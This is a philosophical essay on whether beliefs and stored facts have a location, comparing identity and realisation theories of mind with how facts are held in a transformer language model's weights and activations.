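# Where Beliefs and Stored Knowledge Are in a Physical System: Identity, Realisation and the Search for Facts in Model Weights

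## What it means to ask where a belief or a stored fact is

Beliefs, memories and stored knowledge depend on something physical, which in a person is chiefly the brain. In a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, it is a very large set of numbers in a computer's memory. Since the 1950s philosophers of mind have argued about how a mental state relates to the physical state underneath it. Their disagreement bears on where in the system a particular belief or fact is, so inspecting the system may not be enough to find it.

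A woman knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She learned it as a child, seldom thinks about it, and would answer at once if a tourist asked her. A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" completes them with "Paris". Where is the knowledge in each case?

The natural answers are "in her head" and "in the model's numbers", and both may be right, but each assumes a particular relation between the knowledge and the physical thing. If the woman's knowledge is identical to a certain state of her neurons, then it is where those neurons are, and a good enough map of her brain would show the place. But the neurons might instead make it true that she knows, much as her heart, lungs and muscles make it true that she is fit. Her heart and lungs have places in her body, but it would be odd to ask which of them her fitness is in. A scan could pick out the same neurons in either case,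 so no one could tell from the scan alone where the knowledge is. Likewise, someone could find the numbers on which the answer "Paris" depends and still have to decide whether those numbers are the knowledge or only support it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the broad philosophical sense of "belief", which covers roughly every case of regarding something as true, even that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a state that relates a subject to a proposition. A woman may believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, while someone else doubts or hopes the same thing. On the traditional analysis, her knowledge is a belief that is also true and justified, so asking where her knowledge is means first asking where the belief is.

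Whether the model believes anything is disputed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe positions that range from calling the idea a category error to ascribing beliefs to the model from its behaviour alone. The term "stored fact" is neutral on this dispute, and we can ask where a stored fact is just as we can ask where a belief is.

### Identity and realisation

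Identity here means numerical identity, the relation each thing has only to itself, rather than the close likeness of two poodles. Its central principle is Leibniz's law: if x is identical with y, then everything true of x is true of y (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Identity*). That includes location, so if the woman's belief is identical to a neural state four centimetres behind her left ear, then that is where the belief is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, accepted that if the brain process is between his ears, then so is the sensation. Critics have used this result as an objection to the view.

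The law can also be used to show that x and y are two things, by finding something true of x and false of y. A difference in what someone knows about x and y is not enough, though, because people can know something about a thing under one name and not under another. The same encyclopedia entry on the identity theory gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. A visitor might know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even though they are the same man. In the same way, the woman can be quite sure what she believes about the tower while knowing nothing about her neurons, and this does not show that the belief and the neural state are distinct.

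Realisation is the relation in which a physical state makes it the case that a system is in some further state. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, the movement of electrons through a pocket calculator's silicon circuits realises an algorithm, and the movement of ions through a person's neural circuits realises a belief that 2 + 2 = 4. The calculator's chip has a weight and a position, while the program it runs has steps that a chip of quite different design could also carry out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the software process for "copy", which can run on many kinds of hardware even though no single physical process occurs on all of them.

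Baysan (2015), in *Realization Relations in Metaphysics*, argues that "realisation" has become an umbrella term for several relations with a common core. The realised property depends on its realiser, and the realiser guarantees the realised property. A guarantee is not enough by itself. Being red and square guarantees being red, yet nothing is red because it is red and square. (The guarantee usually takes more than one patch of brain, which is why philosophers separate a core realiser, the part that varies with the particular mental state, from a total realiser, which adds everything else the guarantee requires.)

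According to Baysan, philosophers generally hold that if P realises Q, then Q does not realise P, and that nothing realises itself. Identity is different, since everything is identical to itself, and if x is y then y is x. On this usage, a realiser cannot be identical to what it realises. But the word has another use. David Lewis and David Armstrong, who both defended a version of the identity theory, took "pain" to refer to whatever physical state has the typical causes and effects of pain. For them, the state that fills that role, and so realises the description, is the pain. Saying that a brain state realises the woman's belief therefore doesn't settle where the belief is, because it leaves open whether the realiser is the belief.

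People say that a program is "in" a calculator, and that is fine, since the program gets its location from the chip. Where the program is on the chip is less clear, because the instructions are stored in one area of memory, the circuits that carry them out are elsewhere, and running the program takes both.

### Types, tokens and standing states

"The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can mean a belief that millions of people share or one person's belief. Philosophers call the first a type and the second a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* traces the distinction to C. S. Peirce, who observed that a printed page may contain about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one such word. Each occurrence is a token with a place on the page, while the word itself is a type, which Peirce thought could not lie on any page.

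So the search for a place has to concern tokens, such as this woman's believing it or this copy of the model. The distinction also splits the claim that mental states are physical states into two. The stronger claim is that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, and the weaker is only that each token mental state is some token physical state, perhaps of different types in different people. The weaker claim is enough to show, by Leibniz's law, that the woman's belief has a location. Liebesman cautions that philosophers dispute whether token mental states are concrete, so being a token does not by itself guarantee that a belief has a location.

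The woman had her belief last night while she was asleep. A belief that persists unused is a standing belief (many philosophers say "dispositional"), and it becomes occurrent when she uses it, for instance when the tourist asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief compares "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina sleeps, with "Corina is running a six-minute mile", which cannot.

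The question of where the standing state is looks different on two pictures of that state. On the storage picture, a representation of the fact sits in memory and is retrieved for use, so there is an item to look for. On the dispositional picture, the woman's belief consists in being prone to say "Paris", to plan her trip accordingly and to be surprised by a map that puts the tower in Lyon, and it need not involve any one stored item. The same entry points out that "the belief" is ambiguous even on the storage picture, since it can mean the stored item or the person's state of having the item stored. Similarly, a library's book is on a shelf, but owning the book is a fact about the library, and it would be strange to look for that fact on the shelf.

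### The parts of a transformer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions improve. After training, the weights normally stay the same while people use the network. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input, and they change with every input.

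The transformer is the dominant design for language models, as Millière and Buckner explain. It works on pieces of text that are whole words or parts of words. Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but this report calls them "word pieces" because philosophers use "token" in a largely unrelated sense. A transformer processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" in the following steps.

The model first turns each word piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. At the start, the vector for "Tower" is the same whether the text is about the Eiffel Tower or the Tower of London. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which typically has an attention block and a feed-forward block.

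The attention block moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how relevant the other positions are and combines their information, weighted by that relevance. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This is how the vector at "Tower" can come to reflect the word "Eiffel", and the vector at "in" can reflect both. The relevance scores are often called "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each input. The model's actual weights are the fixed numbers that determine how it computes these scores.

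The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one large table of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second table to get back to a vector of the original length. In symbols, leaving out some details that vary between models:

FF(h) = W₂ · f(W₁ · h)

Here h is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights, and f is the simple function. One can think of each row of W₁ as a test for some pattern in the vector, and of the matching column of W₂ as what the block contributes when the test is positive.

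Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h → h + attention output → h + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector that goes from layer to layer is a running total, which many researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every word piece in its vocabulary. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities.

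Weights are the natural candidate for a model's standing knowledge because they persist between prompts, when nothing is running. Training also changes them, so they account for the difference between a model that has learned where the tower is and an untrained one of the same design. Activations exist only while the model processes an input, so they are the natural candidate for the information it is using at the moment. A prompt can supply a fact that the weights lack. If it states that the invented village of Ostrava Minor is in Peru, the model can use that information without any change to its weights. In the brain, connection strengths roughly correspond to weights and the firing of neurons to activations, although a brain's connections keep changing as it works.

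The parallel with standing and occurrent belief is imperfect, however. One copy of the weights can serve many prompts at once, so a single standing state may underlie hundreds of simultaneous completions about the tower, and nothing quite like that happens in the woman. The weights also do nothing until hardware runs them on an input, so one could say that the standing knowledge belongs to the model as a working whole. Millière and Buckner's tests for whether a model represents something apply to activations. An activation pattern must carry information about a feature, and the model must use that information, so what the weights hold between prompts needs some further account.

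### Three questions and three views

"Where is it?" is easily confused with "What is it?" and "What is it made of?". Baysan discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Wilson that separates these questions. A dollar bill is made of paper and may be in someone's wallet, but it is a dollar partly because it came from the central bank in the right way. A perfect forgery could be made of the same paper and lie in the same wallet without being a dollar. So a full description of a thing's material and location can leave out what it is.

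We can therefore ask what the woman's believing consists in, which cells and connections underlie it, and whether it has a location in her. These questions are even easier to confuse in the model's case. In model editing, researchers can change some of a model's weights so that it completes the sentence with "Rome". The edit shows that the model's answer depends on those weights, but it doesn't by itself show that the fact is made up of them or that it is located there, which are two separate claims.

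Identity theorists have stated their view in different ways. U. T. Place, whose 1956 paper helped to start the modern debate, preferred to speak of constitution, with examples such as "This table is an old packing case". Smart meant identity in the logician's sense. On his version, unlike Place's, Leibniz's law implies without any further assumption that a mental state is located where the brain state is.

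Three views of how a belief relates to the believer's physical states give different answers about where the belief is. On the identity view, a belief is a physical state of the believer and is wherever that state is. On the realisation view, a physical state makes it true that the believer has the belief, but the state is not the belief itself, so the belief is not necessarily where the state is. On the whole-system view, a belief belongs to the believer as a whole and is not located in any of the believer's parts.

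## The identity view: a belief is where its physical state is

The identity theory began as a theory of sensations, and its founders did not apply it to beliefs. Only a later extension of the theory places the woman's knowledge about the Eiffel Tower in her head, and that extension needs its own argument.

### From correlation to identity

Place (1956), in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, argued that consciousness could be a process in the brain. By consciousness he meant such things as pains, mental images and the way things look and sound. He offered this as a scientific hypothesis, like the claim that lightning is a motion of electric charges. "Sensation" and "brain process" could refer to the same thing even though they differ in meaning, as they must if people can describe their sensations while knowing nothing about brains. "Cloud" and "mass of tiny particles" also differ in meaning,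 yet anyone who walks into a cloud finds only droplets.

Examining a pain more closely doesn't reveal nerve cells, so Place needed another test for when two sets of observations are of the same event. Correlation isn't enough, since the tides vary with the moon but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. Lightning counts as a motion of electric charges because that motion explains why an onlooker sees and reports a flash. By the same test, if events in a person's brain explain why she reports the sensations she does, her reports and the brain measurements are about the same process.

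In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) argued that saying sensations are correlated with brain processes already treats them as something extra, because nothing can be correlated with itself, just as a detective can correlate footprints with a burglar but not the burglar with himself. If sensations were something extra, basic laws would have to tie each one to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons, and Smart could not believe in such laws.

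Smart also thought that experiments could show that sensations go with the brain rather than the heart, but not whether they are brain processes or non-physical by-products with no effects, because the observations would be the same either way. He chose the identity view because it is simpler. He compared the by-product theory to Philip Gosse's claim that the earth began about 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks, a claim that fits all the evidence but leaves millions of facts unexplained.

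Simplicity may not be a strong reason to accept the identity view. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, point out that "these two categories are one" is not obviously a safer claim than "these two categories are two", so preferring the first may be more a matter of taste than of evidence. An argument from explanation is stronger. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind, identity theory of* (2019) notes that if Superman is Clark Kent, we can see why appearances of one go with appearances of the other. Smart's burglar example might seem to rule this out, since nothing correlates with itself. Gozzano and Hill answer that what needs explaining is a general statement, "X occurs when and only when Y occurs", which can be true and informative even if "X" and "Y" name the same thing. The argument needs a tight correlation to start from, and the usual examples are pains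 and tastes rather than beliefs.

### Bringing beliefs in

Place had little doubt that knowing, believing and remembering were dispositions to behave. Smart leaned the same way at the time, according to Polger's *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, a defence of the theory written for the fiftieth anniversary of Smart's paper. Place later compared beliefs to the horsepower of a car. Horsepower depends on the engine, and a mechanic can raise it by working on the cylinders, but it isn't a separate part that could be found beside them. So the first identity theory gave a location to the woman's headache but not to her knowledge of Paris.

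In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), David Armstrong identified beliefs and desires with states of the brain. His view depends on what a disposition is, such as the brittleness of glass. Armstrong held that brittleness is the physical state that makes the glass break easily when something hits it, roughly the way its molecules bond, and not just the fact that it would break. A window has that state even while nothing is hitting it. In the same way, whatever makes a woman say "Paris" when someone asks her for the capital of France is in her while she sleeps, and for Armstrong that standing state is her belief.

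Smart came to agree with Armstrong, but Place did not and was still debating the point in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the identity theory, Place thought they disagreed about the nature of dispositions, not about the neural basis of mental states. He seems right, since the two sides could agree on every fact about the woman's neurons and still disagree about whether her belief was a state of those neurons.

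Lewis (1966), *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, gives a reason to side with Armstrong, though. David Lewis recommended treating a supposed disposition as a state defined by its typical causes and effects, which can exist even when something blocks those effects. If the woman became totally and permanently paralysed, she would never again say "Paris" or set off for it, but most people would say that she still knew where the tower was. This is hard to explain purely in terms of behaviour. A dispositionalist who also counts inner reactions can reply that a wrong map would still surprise her. But surprise is another mental state, so this reply no longer defines belief by behaviour alone.

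### The state that fills the role

Lewis's main argument concerned experiences, but he soon applied the approach to mental states in general. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* he treated everyday psychology as a theory, and its terms as names for whatever states stand in the causal relations that the theory describes. For the woman's belief, the argument runs:

1. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is the state that fills a certain causal role. Lessons and maps typically cause it, and together with her other states it typically causes her to answer "Paris", to book the right train and to be surprised by a map that puts the tower in Lyon.
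2. In her, neural state N fills that role.
3. So the belief is neural state N.

Lewis took premises of the first kind to be true by the meanings of the words. They do not presuppose materialism, so someone who thought that mental states were pulsations of ectoplasm could accept them. The second premise is a matter of fact, which Lewis supported with the hypothesis that physical events never need a non-physical explanation. The woman's speaking is a physical event. If her belief helps to cause it, the belief must be something physical, and nobody has a better candidate than a state of her neurons. The conclusion then follows by logic, without appealing to simplicity.

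His model was a combination lock for a bicycle chain. The state of being unlocked is defined by its typical cause, setting the combination, and its typical effect, that the lock opens when gently pulled. Someone who takes such a lock apart discovers that the alignment of slots in a row of discs has exactly this cause and effect. So for locks of this kind, the alignment of the slots is the state of being unlocked.

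If the belief is N, and N is in a certain region of the woman's brain, then by Leibniz's law the belief is in that region. Likewise, the lock's being unlocked is inside its casing, where the discs are. That sounds odd, and a distinction Lewis drew explains some of the oddness. He distinguished the state that fills the role from the attribute of being in some state or other that fills it. Only the state is N, so the argument locates the woman's belief but not her having the belief. Anyone who thinks that "belief" properly names the attribute will reject the first premise, and with it this argument for the belief's location. The identity view and the realisation view disagree mainly about that premise.

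Even if we accept the argument, it also leaves open how large N is. N might be a few connections or a pattern across much of the cortex. Gozzano and Hill raise the same issue about consolidation, the process that turns passing events into lasting memories. If consolidation is a neural process, it might occur in large networks, in single neurons or in molecules. The argument also doesn't guarantee that N serves only this belief. Lewis himself thought that beliefs might be more like the many pieces of information in one map, in which case the argument would locate only the map.

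The argument carries over to a language model if we speak of a stored fact instead of a belief. The stored fact would be the state that typically results from training on text about the Eiffel Tower and typically causes the model to output "Paris". If some setting of the weights fills that role, the fact is that setting, and it is located wherever the hardware stores those numbers. Showing that certain weights affect the answer doesn't show that they fill the role. A bent shackle will stop a bicycle lock from opening, but the shackle is not where the combination takes effect.

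### Typical for whom?

Lewis's roles consist of typical causes and effects, so he had to say in whom they are typical. "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) describes two test cases. A madman is sometimes in the brain state that fills the role of pain in other people, but it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. A Martian dislikes and avoids pain just as people do, but he has a hydraulic mind, and the state that fills the role in him is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted his theory to count both as being in pain. He therefore proposed that someone is in pain if he is in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population.

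Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists four conditions that Lewis thought could make a population appropriate: it is us, since "pain" is our word; the individual belongs to it; he is not exceptional in it; or it is a natural kind, such as a species. Ordinary people meet all four conditions. The Martian fails only the first, and the madman fails only the third.

On this account, if someone pinches the Martian's arm, his pain is in his feet, because that is where the cavities are. The madman's pain is in the same part of the brain as everyone else's, although it has none of the usual causes or effects. Where a mental state is, and even whether someone has it, depends partly on other individuals. If enough of them died or changed, the madman could stop being in pain without any change in him.

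Elliott raises a related problem in the draft *Of Mice and Madmen*. A state's typical role in a population hardly changes if we reassign one individual's state from one group to another. So unless something restricts how we may group states, anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs. Elliott does not reject Lewis's general approach because of this, but the problem suggests that the approach needs a prior account of which physical states are of the same kind.

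The choice of population matters for a language model. Engineers can run thousands of copies of one set of weights, and each weight has the same function in every copy. Suppose damage to one copy's last layers makes it produce nonsense whenever the tower comes up, but the weights that supply "Paris" in the other copies are still intact in this one. Relative to those copies, it is like the madman, and it still stores the fact in the usual place. Now take a wider population, such as all the models of one design trained on similar text from different random starting weights. These models may have no common filler, because training need not put the fact in the same weights each time.

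One could also treat the model as one of a kind. In the postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", Lewis (1983) considered how to work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts, and wrote that the facts about Karl alone would be the right starting point only if Karl were a unique being. For a unique model, "typical" could only mean typical over its own prompts. The damaged model would then have no stored fact about the tower, because nothing in it would reliably play that fact's role. So whether the same weights on the same chip are a stored fact depends on the comparison, and Lewis's conditions do not clearly determine which comparison to use for a machine.

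### Do thoughts have a place at all?

Critics of the identity theory used location to argue against it. Lee (2004) sets out Jerome Shaffer's version in *Shaffer's Spatial Argument*. On this argument, if certain brain events are mental events, then those mental events occur somewhere in the body, because the brain events do. But mental events do not occur anywhere in the body, so the brain events are not mental events. The reason given for the second premise is that it would make no sense to say that a thought occurred in a particular place, such as two centimetres above the left ear.

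Location was one of several properties that seemed to cause this trouble. In a mock dialogue in *Brains and Behaviour*, Putnam (1968) has a philosopher object that a brain event has an intensity in volts and a feeling of pain does not, so that "it is two things that are correlated, not one". In *Mind-Body Identity*, Rorty (1965) stated the general worry that Leibniz's law seems to force identity theorists to speak of dim or false brain processes and of mental phenomena that are swift or have a position in space. Norman Malcolm went further and concluded that Smart's theory was unintelligible rather than false, as Hoffman (1967) reports in *Malcolm and Smart on Brain-Mind Identity*.

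The objection is weak in the case of falsehood, which is the case that bears directly on belief. Suppose someone writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" on a sheet of paper. The written sentence is nine centimetres long, lies near the top of the page and is false. These are all properties of one inscription, though we rarely mention its length and its falsehood together. A neural state could likewise have a position and be a false belief.

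Smart answered two objections about space. An after-image, the patch of colour that someone seems to see after looking at a bright light, is not in physical space, but Smart identified the brain process with the experience of having the after-image, not with the patch. The other objection was that nobody calls an experience swift or circular. Smart replied that people had not yet given such talk a meaning, but could easily adopt a convention that gave it one.

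Shaffer made a proposal of this kind in 1961. He said that we currently have no rules for asserting or denying that a thought occurred in a certain part of the body. If scientists found a one-to-one correspondence between thoughts and brain processes, we could adopt a rule that each thought is where its corresponding brain process is, which would remove the obstacle to identity. Malcolm (1964), in *Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory*, found this ingenious but rejected it. He argued that, given how the rule was adopted, saying that a thought was in a certain place could only be a short way of saying that the corresponding brain process was there.

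Malcolm is right about the rule. A court that needs to put a debt somewhere can rule that it is where the debtor lives, but then we learn nothing from the debt's location except the debtor's address. A dualist who believed in the one-to-one correspondence could adopt Shaffer's rule without giving up dualism, so the rule can't favour identity. Malcolm also noticed how Place's cloud differs from a thought. He suggested that Place would not have called the cloud a mass of droplets unless he had assumed that both occupied the same region at the same time. We can see where the cloud is before we know anything about droplets, so finding droplets there is evidence that the two are the same thing. We have no independent way to find out where a thought is.

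But the identity theorist does not need the rule, and the objection fails for another reason. A thing can have a property even if people now have no use for a sentence that says so. Lightning had a current before anyone knew about electricity, when it would have made no sense to ask about it. Lewis called the principle that experiences have no location "a metaphysical prejudice". He added that events and states are arguably abstract, and that if experiences lack a place in some strict sense for that reason, neural events lack one in the same sense, so the two still do not differ.

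So Malcolm defeats Shaffer's rule, but the location objection does not defeat the identity theory. If we have independent grounds for identity, such as Lewis's two premises, we can discover where a belief is by finding the brain state. From a correlation alone, we learn only where the correlated brain state is. A neuroscientist who finds cells that fire whenever the woman thinks of the tower still needs a premise about what thinking is before concluding anything about where the belief is.

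### Kinds and single cases

Identity theorists disagree about whether types of mental state are identical to types of physical state, or whether the identity holds only between individual states (tokens). Token identity gives this woman's belief a place but implies nothing about where the same belief is in anyone else, so a perfect map of her brain might be useless for finding it in her brother. Type identity implies that his belief is a neural state of the same kind as hers, but not that it is in the same part of the brain. The same neural kind could occur on the left in one person and on the right in another, just as two fires in different rooms are the same kind of process. Type identity implies a common place only if the neural kind is defined partly by location, as "activity in the somatosensory cortex" is.

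The best-known token theory is Donald Davidson's. He held that mental events cause physical ones, as when the woman's noticing a question leads her to speak, and that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. But he held that no strict law can use the vocabulary of belief and desire. The laws must therefore cover mental events under physical descriptions, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. On this view each mental event has a location, but no law links kinds of belief to kinds of brain state, so there is no general method for finding where a given mental event is. Davidson's argument applies to events, such as the woman's recalling the tower when the tourist asks. The standing belief she has while asleep is a state, and extending the argument to it takes a further step. Some philosophers deny that there are particular states of that sort to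 locate.

Smart came to think that the two versions differed only in degree. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he expects his toothache today to be very like yesterday's, quite like his wife's and somewhat like his cat's. How many of these count as the same type depends on how abstractly we describe them, just as two hedges cut into peacocks have the same shape if we ignore the details of their twigs. Lewis's identities, which hold for one population at a time, fall somewhere in between.

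Polger defends the stronger, type version for sensations. He agrees with Smart on most points but drops Smart's claim that the identity is contingent, or could have failed to hold. Early identity theorists said this because they assumed that any necessary truth could be known without investigation. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that some necessary truths can't be known that way. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, yet water could not have been anything else. Polger holds that sensations are necessarily brain processes and that we learn this by investigation. This also weakens arguments based on what it makes sense to say, since how people use a word need not reveal the nature of the thing it names.

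In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis still calls mental states contingently identical to neural states, because a mental term picks out whatever fills the role and something else might have filled it. So Lewis can allow that a Martian's pain is in his feet. Polger would have to deny that the Martian has our kind of pain, or else find a kind of process that the Martian's feet and our brains share. He thinks there is only weak evidence for actual cases in which different physical kinds produce the same kind of sensation.

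His defence covers only sensations, however, as is typical. Most type theorists exclude beliefs, according to Gozzano and Hill, because what makes a state a belief about Cleopatra includes relations to Cleopatra, who is outside the believer's head, as the Eiffel Tower is outside the woman's. Token identity is compatible with this. Davidson compared such states to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn is entirely on the skin. Type identity can't use the same reply, because a lamp could cause exactly the same skin damage and it would not be sunburn. Likewise, the woman's neural state is a belief about the tower and is in her head, but an exactly similar state with no connection to the tower might not be a belief about it.

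## The realisation view: a belief depends on its physical base without being that base

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of what it does, not what it is made of. In a deliberately simple example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes pain as a state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing and the belief that something is wrong with the body. On this account, any creature with such a state is in pain, whether the state is neurons firing or something in a Martian's silicon.

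Lewis's argument for identity started from the same idea, but many functionalists draw a different conclusion from it. *Kim's Functionalism* (1997) describes a strict version, usually called role functionalism, on which being in pain is being in some internal state or other that has the typical causes and effects of pain. Applied to the woman who knows where the Eiffel Tower is, the view is:

She has the belief if and only if there is a state x such that she is in x, and x plays role R.

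Here R is the causal role that Lewis assigns to the belief in his argument. Her neural state N makes the right-hand side true, but N doesn't appear in it, and any other state with role R would also have made it true.

Lewis took "her belief" to name the state x, so for him her belief is N. A role functionalist takes the phrase to name her having some such state, so N realises the belief but is not identical to it.

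A football team's goalkeeper stands between the posts, and the team still has a goalkeeper when a substitute takes over. If the state of having a goalkeeper is anywhere, it is where the team is rather than between the posts. Similarly, on this view, if the woman's belief is anywhere, it is where she is, even if N is in one small part of her brain.

A belief's role involves other mental states, so defining the belief by its role could be circular. The woman's belief leads her to book a train to Paris only if she also wants to see the tower, and any definition of that desire will mention beliefs. Functionalists therefore define the states together, using a method that Lewis built on work by Frank Ramsey. They write down what a psychological theory claims about the states, replace each mental term with a variable, and say that there are states related in that way. For example, there are states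 x and y such that maps tend to cause x, admiring photographs of the tower tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause someone to book a train. Lewis and the role functionalist can both accept this sentence, but they disagree about whether the belief is x itself or the property of having a state that plays x's role.

### What realising a belief could amount to

If N isn't the belief, the role functionalist needs to say how the two are related. Philosophers have given four main accounts of this relation, and they don't all imply the same location for the belief.

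On the role-and-occupant account, P realises Q if Q is the property of having some property that plays a certain role, and P plays that role. *Realization* (Wilson and Craver 2006) uses the example of a mousetrap, a device that takes in live or free mice and delivers dead or confined ones. A spring trap, a cage or a pit can each do that. In the woman's case, N plays the role, and a map of her brain could show where N is. The map would not show the belief as a second item beside N, because having a property that plays the role isn't a further thing in the brain.

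But if N does everything that the role requires, the belief seems to cause nothing. N makes her say "Paris", so her believing that the tower is in Paris appears not to. Baysan reports Sydney Shoemaker's complaint that the account makes this true "by stipulation". Jaegwon Kim answered that a mental property inherits its causal powers, so each instance of the belief has the powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. This gives the belief some effects but creates a problem for the role functionalist, because if an instance of the belief has exactly the powers that N has, it is hard to see why it isn't N.

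Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson tried to explain how the belief can have effects while being distinct from N. On their subset account, P realises Q if Q has some, but not all, of P's causal powers. A review of Shoemaker's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his example of the belief that it is raining. This belief, together with a desire to keep dry and the belief that umbrellas keep off rain, makes someone take an umbrella. The neural state that realises the belief has that power too, along with others that the belief lacks, such as the power to affect a nearby electrode. The belief and the neural state are not rival causes of the person taking the umbrella, just as a crowd and its front row are not rival causes of a gate opening when the front row pushes it.

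Melnyk objects in *Realization and the Formulation of Physicalism* that even if N gives the woman every power the belief would have given her, it doesn't follow that she has the belief, because a property is distinct from the powers it confers. He suggests that Shoemaker could respond by saying that having a property on a given occasion just is having a certain cluster of powers. Anyone who has the larger cluster then automatically has the smaller one. Melnyk doubts that this works for every property. Being a mother, for example, seems to require a certain history as well as certain powers.

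The repair matters for location because it makes this case of the belief literally a part of this case of N. The part is a selection from what the tissue can do, rather than a smaller piece of tissue, so it is presumably where N is. However, Baysan also reports the objection that wholes normally depend on their parts, so the neural state would depend on the belief, when physicalists want the belief to depend on the neural state. He suggests treating "part" as a metaphor, which answers the objection but also removes the reason for thinking that the belief is where N is.

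Stephen Yablo compared mental properties to red and physical ones to scarlet. Red is a determinable, a property that things can have in more specific ways, and scarlet is one of its determinates. On this account, P realises Q if having P is having Q in a specific way. When a driver stops because the light is red, the light's exact shade doesn't compete with its redness as the reason. The redness is also in the same place as the scarlet, because the same surface has both. If beliefs work like this, the woman's belief is wherever the more specific physical property is. That may still be the whole of her, since the property could be having neurons connected in a certain way, and she is what has that property.

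The comparison with colour faces an objection about the most specific mental properties. Eric Funkhouser imagined a pain so exact in its quality and intensity that no pain could be more specific. It still needs a physical realiser, but by hypothesis it has no determinates, so its realiser must be related to it in some other way. Jessica Wilson replied that "most specific" is relative to a science, so a property can be as specific as psychology allows and still leave room for more specific properties in physics. This blocks the objection but weakens the likeness to colour. Two shades of red differ in colour, but two people whose neurons differ slightly may not differ at all in what they believe or how firmly.

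On the part-whole account, properties of a thing's parts realise a property of the whole. Carl Gillett defines this as the whole having the powers distinctive of the property in virtue of powers that other properties give to it or its parts, and not the other way round. His example is the hardness of a diamond. White (2018) explains in *The Realization of Qualia, Persons, and Artifacts* that a hard diamond can scratch other surfaces without being scratched by them, while its atoms have the power to form bonds that hold under stress. No atom can scratch anything, so the diamond's power to scratch isn't among its atoms' powers, although the subset account would require it to be. Hardness is a property of the whole diamond, even though the bonds are at particular places within it.

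Endicott, in *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, objects that Gillett's definition depends entirely on the phrase "in virtue of", which Gillett leaves unexplained. Without that phrase, the definition would suit even someone who thought wholes acquire new powers by brute law. Endicott would require the parts and their properties to explain the property of the whole, for instance by showing how a mechanism works.

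Wilson and Craver describe such a mechanism, a channel that lets sodium into a neuron at the start of an electrical pulse. The channel is a protein that runs through the cell's membrane and contains coiled stretches with evenly spaced positive charges. While the cell is at rest, positive charge outside it holds the coils in place. When signals from other cells weaken this hold, the coils turn outward, the channel's closed shape becomes unstable, and the channel opens. The coils and charges inside the channel explain, at least in outline, why it responds to voltage, but opening is something only the whole channel does.

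A language model's answer about the tower is more like the sodium channel's opening than like a colour. Many blocks contribute to the answer, and none of them completes the sentence alone. If storing the fact means being able to complete such sentences, then the network as a whole stores it, although each contributing part has its own location.

Baysan holds that "realisation" is an umbrella term, which allows all four accounts to be right about different relations, and White holds a similar view. If so, learning that N realises the woman's belief is not enough to locate it, because we also need to know which relation the speaker means. A belief that is a part of N is where N is, but a belief that N's parts help to explain may belong only to the woman.

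### Core and total realisers

Philosophers often use "C-fibre stimulation", the firing of thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, to stand for whatever neural event realises pain. Suppose a man stubs his toe and his C-fibres fire. When the pain stops, so does the firing, while most of his nervous system carries on as before. The firing therefore seems to make the difference between his being in pain and not.

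Suppose a scientist keeps some C-fibres alive in a dish and stimulates them. The fibres fire, but nobody is in pain. A realiser is supposed to guarantee what it realises, and the firing doesn't guarantee pain. The dish lacks the rest of the system in which the firing has its usual causes and effects. Robert Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, lists the parts of that system: receptors in the skin, nerve fibres, neurons in the spinal cord, parts of the brainstem and thalamus, and an area of the cortex.

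Shoemaker's 1981 distinction between core and total realisers deals with such cases. The firing is only the core realiser of the man's pain, and the total realiser also includes whatever else is needed to guarantee the pain. Robert Wilson counts only states of the relevant system as part of the total realiser. He excludes the length of the man's toenails, which has nothing to do with the system, and the oxygen in the air, which is a background condition the system needs to work.

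Baysan points out that if the laws of nature could have been different, even a complete state of the nervous system would not guarantee pain in every possible world, since the same state might have quite different effects under other laws. One could restore the guarantee by adding the laws to the total realiser, but the realiser would then include something that has no location. For the question of where a belief is, it seems reasonable to hold the laws fixed.

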